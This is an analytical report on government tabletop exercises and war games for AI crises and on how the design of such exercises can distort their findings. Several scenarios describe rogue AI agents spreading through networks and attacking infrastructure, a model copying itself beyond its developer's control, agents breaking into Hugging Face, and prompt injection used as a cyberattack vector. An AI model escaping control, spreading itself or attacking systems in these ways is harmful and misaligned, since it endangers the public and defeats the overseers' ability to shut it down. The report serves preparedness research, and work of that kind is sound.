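In the discussions, officials identified six priorities for preparation. The first was to agree on escalation thresholds in advance. The second was a systematic review of cyber defences, because national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical systems were and so could not decide what to protect first. The third was independent technical staff who could evaluate a model without relying on its developer.

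In the simulated crises, governments needed a regular flow of information from developers, and officials thought public funding and procurement could give governments the leverage to get it. Officials found that giving specific, practical advice to the people most exposed was more useful than issuing a general warning or saying nothing. They also wanted international arrangements that could start quickly, because negotiating during the crisis was too slow.

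Funding and procurement would have given the cabinet leverage over FlowGPT's developer, which depended on the state, but little over an open-weight developer that wanted no public money, especially a foreign one. Independent evaluators would help in both turns, arguably more in the second, because they could download the rival model and test it without permission.

### Robot Insurgency

The American series covers a wider range of crises. The table shows the scenarios for which RAND has published results.

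| Scenario | Scale | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 sessions | China starts a US$200 billion AGI programme; an American company then says it has reached AGI |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 sessions, 50 players | A deadly cyberattack turns out to be the work of uncontrolled AI agents |
| Viral Uplift | 10 sessions, 119 participants | An AI-designed virus escapes and causes a pandemic |
| Societal Warfare | 7 sessions | China exploits domestic anger about AI, then AI infrastructure comes under physical attack |
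| Cyber Surprise and four others | 26 sessions in all | Several crises in which AI outpaces governance |

Robot Insurgency begins with a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, with similar attacks reported worldwide. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and are taking over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

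In every run, the players' advice in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the incident an act of war and wanted to move first in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could not mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time, so a wrong guess in the first turn could have left the players without the partner they needed in the second.

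Players in all four runs therefore wanted the government to invest in analysing AI-enabled attacks and identifying the attacker quickly. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous machines.

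All four groups wanted to shut down systems that the attacker might have infected, but they doubted that the government could do it. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. The government would also need cooperation from the many companies that make and operate the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested that a shutdown switch would have to be a physical part of each machine, since an attacker who controlled the software could ignore a command. In two runs, players worried about security and civil rights if such switches became common.

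Participants in the 1995 exercises broadly agreed that shutting down a whole infrastructure would not work as a defence, and some doubted it was possible in a crisis. The later players asked for something more selective, but this raised the same doubt about whether it could be done.

Players disagreed most sharply about the public's role. Two groups discussed what to tell people once they knew that machines were dangerous. Some players thought citizens should help, perhaps by destroying robots and vehicles that posed a threat. Others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government needed a communications plan.

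Players had few good ideas for fighting the agents themselves. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which participants in Ottawa had also considered. They wanted someone to study what goals a rogue AI might have, in case communication was possible. One group pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and computer networks that the whole response depended on. All four groups wanted to set up a back channel with China about rogue AI before any crisis.

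### Pandemics, influence campaigns and a race to AGI

Players in the biological exercises disagreed about where to intervene. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a pandemic that starts with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus, while several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. The players debated whether AI merely worsens existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people most likely to misuse them.

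The two debates are related. Watching people who already have a laboratory and training may be enough if AI helps only them. But if it lets many more people design a virus, there will be too many to watch, and restricting the models becomes more attractive. Restrictions could also slow legitimate medicine and commerce, and the players weighed that too.

The players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. These would also help against a natural outbreak, so a government could justify paying for them without settling either debate. They also wanted more intelligence on who was acquiring the weapons, and had to consider which actions by another country should trigger a response.

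RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes a slower crisis, in which China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about lost jobs and unsafe AI, and the campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, struggled to tell protest from foreign influence, and cyber intrusion from physical attack. They could not decide in time who was responsible or how to respond. They also doubted that the usual diplomatic, economic and cyber measures would be enough.

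The players concluded that hostile messages worked because the targeted people already distrusted the government and AI companies, not because the messages were convincing. RAND therefore recommends retraining workers, improving AI literacy and getting credible safety commitments from companies. The players may be right, but they were playing senior security officials responding to a fictional public. Surveys or experiments with real audiences would be much better evidence of why people believe such messages.

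Other recommendations are closer to the players' own roles. RAND wants the government to decide clearly who leads the response to campaigns that cross state borders, clarify each agency's powers, and form partnerships with AI developers and online platforms before a crisis. It also recommends that the United States and its allies set up a way to identify attackers jointly.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the clearest division over strategy. In the scenario's first turn, American intelligence learns that China plans to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading US company says its system has passed a performance threshold that amounts to AGI and asks the government for direct support.

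The players first had to judge whether either claim was credible. They wanted the government to be able to assess frontier AI in both countries, and to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage were more willing to bypass normal government procedures. Players often proposed capital investment and looser energy regulation to speed up American companies, and some proposals included giving the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

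Players who worried most about falling behind China recommended speeding up American progress or obstructing China's. Those who worried more about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China. Better technical information could narrow this disagreement, for example by showing that the company's claim was exaggerated, but a president would still have to decide how much extra risk of war or of losing control of AI to accept for a lead.

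RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* combines the results of Cyber Surprise with those of four other scenarios. It covers 26 games played between June 2025 and February 2026, including games about business and civil society, European energy, and energy on the Korean peninsula, and one called Remote Control. RAND looked for the preparations players thought necessary if public trust, the economy and technical control of AI all broke down together. Because the report draws on five different crises, its general conclusions are stronger evidence about AI emergencies as a whole than about cyberattacks.

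RAND's *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes a separate game that simulates national leaders' decisions as they develop AGI and bring it into their economies and armed forces. The game is less about managing an emergency and explores how these developments might change relations between countries.

### Members of Congress against an AI opponent

On 21 July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, held a war game for members and staff of the House of Representatives committees on homeland security and China. Defense One's *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026) names three Republican and two Democratic participants. Reporters had to leave before play began, so most of what outsiders know about the game itself comes from its hosts.

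In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China had begun a huge military exercise around Taiwan, and American officials couldn't tell whether it was a threat, a blockade or the start of an invasion. Intelligence analysts suspected that Chinese hackers were attacking the ports, railways and airports that the United States would use to move its forces. The lawmakers had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that owned them, and whether sending forces would deter China or escalate the crisis.

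CSIS's *Red Kraken* is named after the AI agent that played Beijing. CSIS trained it on Chinese military doctrine and records of more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets. Five were traditional: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The other five involved AI or the data it depends on, including misinformation, logistics software and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for an AI system to follow. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

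The lawmakers spread their first tokens between the two groups of targets. Red Kraken concentrated on the West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while railways and aviation kept running. In the second move, the lawmakers protected the main transport hubs but left commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again, along with logistics software and the IT companies that connect shippers to the military. In the third move, it attacked the data and AI systems used to schedule and route cargo, which the lawmakers had not defended.

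Under the scoring rule, a defender who spreads tokens across many targets does poorly. Suppose each side has 20 tokens. If the defender puts two on every target, an attacker can put five on each of four targets and win all four. A real port authority can sometimes do better, because one security measure, such as stronger login checks, may protect several systems.

CSIS concludes that China could delay an American deployment without doing permanent damage, and that the US government should protect the commercial software behind military transport as well as the ports. The warning is plausible and specific enough for the Pentagon to check which companies it depends on. CSIS's claim that the agent imitated Beijing effectively is harder to accept. The agent's attacks resembled those of known Chinese hacking groups, but CSIS had trained it on Chinese operations, so the resemblance doesn't show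 that the agent would predict what China does next.

CSIS wants Congress to fund more games with AI opponents, test draft bills against them, and extend the law on sharing cyber threat information for longer when it renews it. Michael McCaul, the Republican who led the members' participation, drew other lessons. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Homeland, China Select Members Participate in War Game Exercise* (2026), he suggested exploring cyber weapons as part of arms sales to allies and said Taiwan was "ill-prepared" militarily and in cybersecurity.

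McCaul also argued at the event for a faster AI race. He said China was three to five months behind the United States, but the committee's statement three days later quotes him as saying it was "no longer months behind us". The game can't have supplied evidence for either estimate. According to the event notice, CSIS's *Opening Remarks* (2026), its purpose was to examine what would follow if China obtained AI as capable as Mythos, Anthropic's model with powerful hacking abilities.

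### Five recurring gaps

The exercises differed in their scenarios, players and rules, but several of the same gaps appeared.

| Gap | European exercises | Robot Insurgency | Societal Warfare | Other exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing thresholds | No agreed point at which attacks become a national crisis | No rules of engagement for an AI attacker | Need for clear escalation strategies | Viral Uplift: uncertain thresholds for escalation and deterrence |
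| Reliance on developers' own accounts | Only voluntary risk assessments to go on | AI expertise mostly in private companies | Too little government insight into frontier AI | Two Moonshots: a company's own claim to have reached AGI |
| Slow attribution | Not a main finding | Players' responses depended on it | Too slow for useful decisions | Congress: suspected attacker, unclear intentions |
| Unclear authority | Need for institutions to coordinate the response | No clear way to order targeted shutdowns | No clear lead between federal and state agencies | Two Moonshots: normal procedures too slow for some responses |
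| Weak channels to allies | Slow negotiations and a dilemma over sharing intelligence | Need for diplomatic plans and a back channel to China | Joint attribution still underdeveloped | Not a main finding |

Attribution hardly appears in the European results because the scenario identified the attackers as criminals. Other similarities and differences may also come from the exercises' design.

Some of these gaps make others worse. The Dalian organisers warned that if a government needs a confirmed cause before it declares a crisis, slow attribution delays everything else. A government can avoid this by basing its threshold on damage. For example, its emergency plan might start when attacks interrupt care at five hospitals within a day, whoever is behind them.

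Attribution can also depend on what the developer discloses. OpenAI itself, for example, revealed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. If a company discovered a similar attack and stayed silent, a government might spend the crucial days investigating a foreign state. A duty to report such incidents could therefore help attribution more than adding government analysts would, at least when a company knows its model has escaped.

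Authority can also be unclear in crises that don't involve AI. RAND's *Inverted Rook* (2026) describes a war game that RAND has played with federal, state and local officials. The game is about attacks on American infrastructure during a war with China. It showed that local responders normally act first and the federal government helps later, which would be too slow if a foreign power were attacking several sectors at once. RAND wants the government to clarify in advance when federal agencies may step in.

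Molander and colleagues identified the same problem in 1996, and their first recommendation was to assign a leader in the White House. Participants in their exercises also found that the United States might not know when it was under attack or by whom, and that its allies' weaknesses could undermine a joint response. They disagreed about whether to combine domestic police work with foreign intelligence, a dispute that would arise again in the copied-model example.

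Across the AI exercises, players agreed more easily on what the government lacked than on how it should use its powers. Hardly anyone objects to faster attribution or better early warning, but players disagreed about cooperating with China, restricting models and encouraging civilians to destroy machines, where each option has serious drawbacks. In a two-hour discussion with no budget, players can ask for every capability they want. The lawmakers had to choose because their tokens were limited, and RAND's biological exercises at least produced a top priority. A finance ministry would need similar rankings from the other exercises.

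*Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) offers officials a set of questions to help them choose a response to AI-enabled cyberattacks. The questions cover options from diplomacy and law enforcement to finance and military action. The paper also recommends further war games. A committee could work through the questions before an exercise and use the session to test its answers.

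### Players and real cabinets

A finding that officials lack something is most useful when it comes from people in a position to know. Senior European officials who say their agencies have no baseline review of cyber defences are credible, and their governments can check the claim. A law student playing a cabinet secretary may not know about an existing plan, particularly a classified one.

The mix of officials and analysts varied widely across the four Robot Insurgency groups. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US government officials and 33 were analysts at RAND or elsewhere. Eleven of the officials were in the fourth session, which had no analysts, while the third session had one official among 12 players. When all four groups noticed the same gap, their agreement suggests that people with different kinds of expertise can see it. That agreement is weaker evidence of how officials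 in particular would behave.

None of the exercises can show how a real cabinet would act. The European officials could discuss the political damage from restricting a national champion, but they didn't risk losing an election or angering investors. They were also playing ministers, who might give such damage more weight than their advisers do. In the American games, players could recommend a confrontation with China in the first turn without facing the consequences. A real committee would also have more than two hours, more staff and access to secret intelligence, which could make its decisions better or worse.

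The exercises are also a poor measure of how dangerous AI is. In 1995, Molander and colleagues looked for a consensus on how serious information warfare was and didn't find one. They noticed that the longer people worked on the subject, the more problems they saw that had no concrete solutions. The participants may have learned something true, or spending hours on a crisis may make it seem more pressing.

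The after-action reports are based on notes taken during the sessions, so they contain no evidence that players later changed a plan or a budget. RAND intends to test some of the players' requests in further exercises. Smith and colleagues propose running Robot Insurgency again with players who can identify the attacker quickly, or who have a finished playbook to criticise. If those players still can't agree on how to shut down the machines, the government will need to work that out with the manufacturers as well as identify attackers faster.

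## How design and facilitation can distort the results

When several groups report the same gap, the gap may be real, or the organisers' rules may have led every group to it. Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise about a race to build advanced AI, is the best AI example for separating these two explanations because its facilitators have published its rules, the patterns they noticed and a list of its limitations.

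### How Intelligence Rising works

Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge began with unstructured role-play in 2017. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) explains that the outcomes therefore depended heavily on the facilitator's view of the world. The later version has fixed roles. Two teams play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies, usually one from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Most teams have two or three players.

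Each turn covers about two years. After negotiating, a team chooses up to two policy actions, which it describes in its own words, and divides its research capacity among AI projects. It can keep any of this secret. The facilitator then resolves all the teams' actions at once, using dice, judgement, and each team's scores for budget and for soft, hard and cyber power.

A "technology tree" fixes the order in which teams can make advances. Radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top. A team that deploys it usually rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some cases every team loses.

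### What three facilitators remembered

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling nearly 200 hours. Its evidence comes from the three lead facilitators, who also helped design the game and write the paper.

A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had not facilitated any of the games, led a structured elicitation, in which people give their judgements separately before comparing them. He gave each facilitator the records of their own games. Each then listed what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, what kept recurring in the games, and how their own views had changed. They then worked together to group the answers by similarity.

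However, the three had been exchanging lessons for years, so their lists were not independent. Their records were also incomplete, with forms for only 17 of the 43 games and client reports for about a quarter. The form asked about eleven themes chosen in advance, including espionage and competition for talent, and both appear in the final list of twelve clusters. Many results are phrased as "most games" or "quite a few", so a reader can't tell whether something happened in 15 games or 35.

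The facilitators reported that teams often stole AI secrets from one another. Companies urged governments to take safety seriously but tended to neglect it themselves until late in the game. Companies usually sided with their own country's government. The few agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly often failed because someone cheated. When one side came close to radically transformative AI, the other often attacked to stop it. No team ever postponed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

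### Which patterns the rules produced

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the game mechanics behind each pattern. The table shows some of the patterns, the rules that favour them, and a change that would test how much the rules matter.

| Reported pattern | Rule or set-up that favours it | Change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams form two national blocs | Only two countries have teams | Add other governments or a developer without a national sponsor |
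| Government policy lags behind companies | Two policy actions per turn; new technology keeps creating problems | Allow more actions or slow the technology |
| Elections disrupt American strategy | A dice roll decides a US election every second turn | Let leadership change in China too |
| Nationalising companies is easier in China | The facilitator requires extra checks for the US government | Use the same checks for both |
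| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may secretly ask each party whether it wants to defect | Leave players to think of cheating themselves |

The pattern in nationalisation does little more than restate the game's rule. The lag in government policy is nearly as circular, because the designers built the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. These rules may well be realistic, since Congress and the courts could obstruct an American government that tried to take over Microsoft. But the evidence for that comes from American law and history, and playing the game 43 times adds nothing to it.

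Patterns that the rules didn't dictate are more informative. Players on the Chinese government and company teams spent most of their turns planning at the same table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams. The failure to postpone deployment may be another such pattern, especially as many players already cared about AI safety. However, the victory conditions encouraged teams to hurry, and a player who deploys an unsafe system on the last turn faces no consequences outside the game. A version in which a team could win by waiting would show how much the incentives mattered.

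The standard guide to such problems is *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), from CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. It divides a game into elements, such as its objectives, scenario, rules and players, and lists the ways each can fail. In one failure, the designers settle the outcome beforehand, intentionally or not. In another, the scenario leaves out realistic options when the game's objectives don't require leaving them out.

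Intelligence Rising leaves room for different outcomes. Games in which players paused AI development often went better. But even when every party kept to a strong agreement, a dice roll typically decided whether the AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say we should all find it unacceptable to leave humanity's survival to dice, but the game's designers chose to include the dice roll. Playing the game can't establish whether real AI developers would face similar odds, because that is an engineering question.

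The designers also made AI progress in the exercise faster than they expected, partly so that players would conclude that progress might surprise them. The faster pace later proved more accurate than the designers' estimates. A scenario that steers players toward a conclusion can therefore turn out to be right, but players who leave expecting fast progress got that expectation from an assumption the designers built in.

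Organisers can check whether a scenario's assumptions are driving the recommendations by running opposed scenarios. Half the groups could play a world in which AI advances quickly and the first country to succeed gains a lasting advantage, while the other half play one in which progress is slow and rivals soon catch up. If both halves ask for better protection of model weights, that request doesn't depend on which scenario they played. The report should disclose when a recommendation does depend on the scenario, as it would if only the groups in the fast scenario wanted to nationalise AI companies.

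Players can also exploit rules that nobody meant them to notice. Weuve and colleagues describe a naval officer playing a computerized navy training game. He kept his radars off until the game changed from two-minute to 30-second turns, a sign that missiles were on their way, then switched them on and fired. An analyst who looked only at the result might have recommended his tactics to the fleet.

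### Who plays, and how they play

The players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, not a cross-section of officials or of the public. In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. Existing groups, such as companies, think tanks and university courses, arranged the other 38, and most of these groups heard of the game by word of mouth.

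Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise made the play more realistic. It probably did, since such players know what a company's AI laboratory can do. But they have also read the same arguments about races and loss of control, and may act them out. In almost every game some team championed AI safety, which the facilitators acknowledge could reflect the players' own views.

Organisers could test whether the choice of participants affects the results by giving the same script to different groups, such as emergency managers in Indonesia, trade officials and AI engineers, and reporting each group's results separately. With a single mixed group, nobody could tell whether a decision came from the scenario or from the most knowledgeable participant.

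Even well-chosen players have to imagine how someone else would act. Western players were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones, but the facilitators doubted that confidence made a portrayal accurate. Americans struggled to switch from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. This weakens one of the paper's bolder observations, that China tends to act more rationally and consistently than the United States to reduce extreme risks, because the people playing China were mostly Europeans and Americans.

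According to Weuve and colleagues, players whose roles are far above their own rank tend to focus on the kinds of decisions they already know. A former ambassador could plausibly play the president, but a junior naval officer would probably miss the wider political consequences. Players can also become more cautious when their boss is present or they expect a public report.

Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, cites research finding that people cannot reliably say what they would have decided with different information. He concludes that decisions in a game are poor predictors of decisions in office, whoever the players are. He thinks beliefs are more stable than choices, so he would have analysts study why players decided as they did.

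The US Naval War College, where Downes-Martin taught, tried this in a 2009 nuclear war game. Its analysts compared what each side meant an action to signal with how its opponent interpreted it. In an AI exercise, the American team might cut off chip exports to gain time for safety research, and the Chinese team might read this as preparation for an attack. A ministry can learn from that misreading even if no president would make that decision. However, Downes-Martin presents the idea that beliefs are stable as a hypothesis, and he accepts that people's accounts of their own beliefs are unreliable too.

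Some evidence does support role-play. Avin and colleagues cite experiments by Green, Graefe and Armstrong in which experts and novices alike were terrible at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they only imagined themselves in the other side's place. Groups that took the roles and interacted did much better. So role-play can produce better forecasts than imagination alone, at least for conflicts with known parties whose real decisions researchers can check. Nobody has checked role-play forecasts against real decisions in a race to radically transformative AI.

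### Adjudicators who supply the outcome

Adjudicators of a traditional war game can calculate how far a shell flies and look up how often similar attacks have succeeded. Downes-Martin points out that nobody has such data for unfamiliar problems like an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the adjudicators must decide what could happen, what does happen and what to tell each team. He concludes that they become the dominant players, although they know no more about the problem than anyone else. His follow-up journal article, *Adjudication* (2013), limits the criticism to games that explore unfamiliar situations, not those that teach officers about well-understood ones.

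The copied-model example is one such case. If the group asks the cloud company to close the account and the adjudicator rules that the model has already moved to another provider, participants will probably conclude that governments need powers over every provider. If the adjudicator rules that the shutdown works, they may conclude that a good contact list is enough. Both rulings are plausible, and the after-action report might present either conclusion as something the participants discovered.

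Weuve and colleagues warn about "hand waving", in which a controller improvises an outcome and nobody writes it down. A simple remedy is to keep a written log of each ruling and the reason for it. An outside adjudicator, preferably one who disagrees with the organisers about AI risk, can then rule on the same decisions without seeing the original outcomes. Downes-Martin also recommends that analysts examine the adjudicators' assumptions as closely as the players'.

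The early version of Intelligence Rising had a simpler check, a debrief in which facilitators revealed whatever they had kept hidden and asked players to record any disagreement with the facilitators' rulings. The check works best when some players know more about the subject than the facilitator does.

### Vivid stories and inflated probabilities

A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one even when logic rules that out. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that Washington and Moscow would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although an invasion of Poland was only one of the events that could lead to a suspension.

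The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested scenario exercises in experiments he described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Specialists considered possible futures for Canada, including some in which Quebec seceded. After working through detailed scenarios, they tended to raise their probabilities for many of these futures, and their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger in the experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas and were usually the better forecasters, because their open-mindedness made it easier for them to find each story convincing.

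The same thing could happen in an AI exercise. Suppose an official puts the chance that a copied AI model causes a national emergency next year at 10%. The facilitator then describes four versions that don't overlap, each with a different culprit making the copy. The official gives 5% to a criminal group, 4% to a foreign state, 4% to the model itself and 3% to an employee. These add up to 16%, which is inconsistent with the official's original estimate of 10%.

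The arithmetic doesn't show which figure is wrong. The official may have forgotten about employees, in which case the exercise improved the estimate. To check, the facilitator can describe the uneventful futures in as much detail as the disasters. Suppose the official gives 60% to a year in which nobody copies a model, 25% to one in which the cloud company shuts the copy down in time, and 10% to one in which the copy runs but does little harm. These add up to 95%, which brings the total for all seven figures to 111%. The official now has to reduce some of them, and has heard reasons why the disasters might not happen as well as reasons why they might.

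Participants can also overestimate the likelihood of a scenario that unfolds over several turns, because each step seems likely on its own. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all four happen is only about 41%.

In the Vancouver election exercise, participants' view of the AI threat barely changed. But the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, who had seen far more simulated crises than any player, reported that their concern about a race, and particularly about a war over AI, had "grown significantly". Their paper can't show whether this was because they learned something about how rivals behave or because they were affected by watching dozens of vivid conflicts under rules they had written.

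Organisers who want probability estimates should collect them privately before the scenario and again some weeks later. Otherwise, they can tell participants at the start that the scenario was chosen to test a plan, regardless of how likely it is.

### Organisers with a policy to promote

Intelligence Rising's two declared purposes are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. These can conflict, because a dull game in which governments cope well might be useful for exploring futures but fail to raise awareness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also disclose how the game has been funded and who owns it. The Long Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic AI risks, initially funded the research. Clients paid for roughly half of the games, and the facilitators were due a fixed fee for those but often waived it. Since 2024 the game has belonged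 to a charity set up partly to raise awareness of AI risks.

The people who set the rules, judged the players' actions and interpreted the results all had similar views, so none of them was likely to object to the others' decisions. That doesn't make their conclusions false. A group that worries about AI is more likely to spend years building an exercise about it, and a company that sells AI has interests of its own.

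Other organisers have interests that are easier to miss. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, helped run the European exercises that led to the conclusion that governments need independent people to test AI models. CSIS built an AI opponent for its congressional war game and then recommended that Congress fund more games with AI opponents. Both recommendations may be sound, but an agency deciding whether to pay for them should look for supporting evidence from someone who would not benefit.

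Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its objectives. They accept that winning support for a doctrine can be a legitimate purpose, and they advise designers to look out for a sponsor's unstated objectives, including any hidden agendas. By their definition, an exercise meant to frighten legislators into passing a bill would be healthy if it frightened them. They acknowledge that a healthy game can have harmful side effects. A reader therefore needs to know an exercise's objective as well as whether the exercise met it.

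Disclosing funding helps, but organisers can do more. Before the exercise, they can give an outsider a list of the recommendations they expect to make. If the final report contains the same list, the exercise may have mainly illustrated what they already believed. They can also publish the script, rules and anonymised rulings so a critic can rerun the exercise with different assumptions. Materials for a classified plan can't be published, but an auditor with clearance could rerun the exercise instead.

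### Language models as players and adjudicators

Many of these remedies require more runs, which are expensive with human players but cheap with language models. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, a system in which models can write the scenario and injects, play the roles, adjudicate, and answer questions about the game afterwards. Snow Globe ran an existing tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute on a consumer graphics chip, while a small group of people needs 20 minutes or more.

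Hogan and Brennen also simulated a dispute between two invented countries 20 times for each combination of leaders. War broke out in one run when both leaders were "doves", in four when one was a "hawk", and in 14 when both were hawks. Hogan and Brennen warn against trusting the raw probabilities. The models playing hawks were also instructed to pursue their aims even if that required starting a war, so the additional wars partly reflect those instructions, much as some patterns in Intelligence Rising follow from its rules. The 20 runs also can't be treated as 20 independent opinions, because they all came from one model with the same training.

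Using a model as the adjudicator makes the results less stable. Epstein (2026) tested this in *Thumb on the scale*, using an exercise about the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. In nine scripted games, players made 378 attempts, each with a stated chance of success. An adjudicator converted each stated chance into a target number for a 20-sided die. Epstein then kept the dice rolls fixed and changed only the adjudicator, so any change in outcome came from the rulings.

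Running a model a second time changed about 3% to 6% of the outcomes when it could only adjust a target set by the rulebook, and about 14% to 16% when it could set the target freely. Such changes can barely affect the totals. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but successes rose only from 271 to 279 because 24 failures became successes and 16 successes became failures.

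The reversals mattered most for conclusions that rested on few rulings. The conclusion that a later generation of AI agents would take up its predecessors' work depended on 15 rulings, and it held in six of the nine games under the rulebook but in all nine under the panel. Every model that Epstein ran twice produced a different count the second time. The conclusion that the actors would adopt a condition on releasing future agents depended on 190 rulings and hardly changed. Organisers of human exercises can likewise count how many rulings a recommendation depends on before they publish it.

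The models also rarely signalled doubt. They could answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings, and the panel was no more likely to disagree with the rulebook when its members disagreed with one another. Epstein had no human adjudicators or correct answers to compare the rulings with, so the test can't show whether people would be more consistent or which rulings were better. It also covers only one scenario, from a project Epstein belongs to. The rulebook was consistent by design but may not have been realistic, since it gave actions an average success chance of 74%, while the players estimated about 59%.

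The most encouraging case of practical use is a simulation of a university's graduation ceremony, described by Li, Das and Shirado (2025) in *What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* They worked on it with the university's emergency team from May 2024 to August 2025, and it grew to 13,000 simulated people who moved and communicated during various emergencies. The team distrusted the simulation at first, but came to trust it after checking the parts they cared about against real data. It then informed volunteer training, evacuation procedures and infrastructure planning, though it did not predict what would happen in a particular emergency.

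Officials can compare a simulated graduation crowd with the real one every year, but they have no such check for a simulated cabinet facing an uncontrolled AI. Li and colleagues also cite concerns that such simulations reproduce stereotypes and that their fluent, concrete output gives decision-makers misplaced confidence. For now, organisers could sensibly use models to rehearse an AI exercise. They can have models play the script 50 times before the event to find unclear injects, loopholes and decisions that always lead to the same outcome, and then run the exercise with the officials who would have to respond.

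### Finding gaps without forecasting

Defenders can accept most of these criticisms and still run exercises, because an exercise only has to suggest problems to look into. Weuve and colleagues write that wargames are about "issues raised, not lessons learned". If an official discovers that nobody in the ministry can reach the cloud company at night, someone can look for the telephone number the next morning, even if the scenario was unlikely, the facilitator was an activist or the participants had volunteered.

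Defending an exercise as a search for gaps works less well when it produces claims about how people will behave. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that good futures almost always require coordination between rivals, and that governments should explore nationalisation early. Officials cannot quickly check the first claim, and its support comes largely from games in which the designers decided how rivalry worked. Organisers who use this defence should not report how often their exercise ended in war as evidence about the real world.

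The choice of scenario can also bias which gaps an exercise finds. An exercise about a US-China race will draw attention to stolen model weights and the lack of a back channel to Beijing. It is unlikely to reveal that a hospital has no way to keep working if its AI supplier fails. All of these gaps may be real, but a government that can afford to fix only one would choose without knowing about the hospital's.

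## How findings become plans, powers and budgets

People who did not attend an exercise often have to close the gaps it reveals, usually months later. In the copied-model example, suppose nobody in the government can reach the cloud company at night. The table traces this gap through six steps and lists evidence that an outsider could ask to see at each one.

| Step | In the copied-model example | Evidence that it happened |
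|---|---|---|
| Recorded gap | Nobody on duty can reach the cloud company at night | A dated entry in the log or after-action report |
| Recommendation | The cybersecurity agency should have a 24-hour contact at each large cloud company | Wording specific enough that the agency could fail to meet it |
| Named owner | The agency's head of operations | Her written acceptance, and later her successor's |
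| Deadline | Three months | A date, and a progress report to someone senior |
| Changed document or power | A contact list, and a contract or law obliging the companies to answer | The old and new versions, and any budget they need |
| Retest | An unannounced call at 3 a.m. | The time it took to reach someone who can close an account |

FEMA publishes a template for the middle of this path, with columns for the corrective action, the responsible organisation, a contact person, and start and completion dates. Filling it in takes an afternoon and creates little obligation to act. Changing the document or power is the first step that affects what officials can do in a crisis, and only the retest shows whether they can do it in practice.

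Even complete evidence would not show that the exercise caused the change. The agency may have already been drafting the contact list, or a real theft may have prompted it. Organisers could make this easier to judge by asking each institution before the exercise which changes it already plans.

### CISA's playbook

CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, went through more of these steps in public than most organisers of AI exercises. After the June 2024 session in Virginia, it drafted a playbook for AI security incidents and tested the draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The agency published the final playbook in January 2025.

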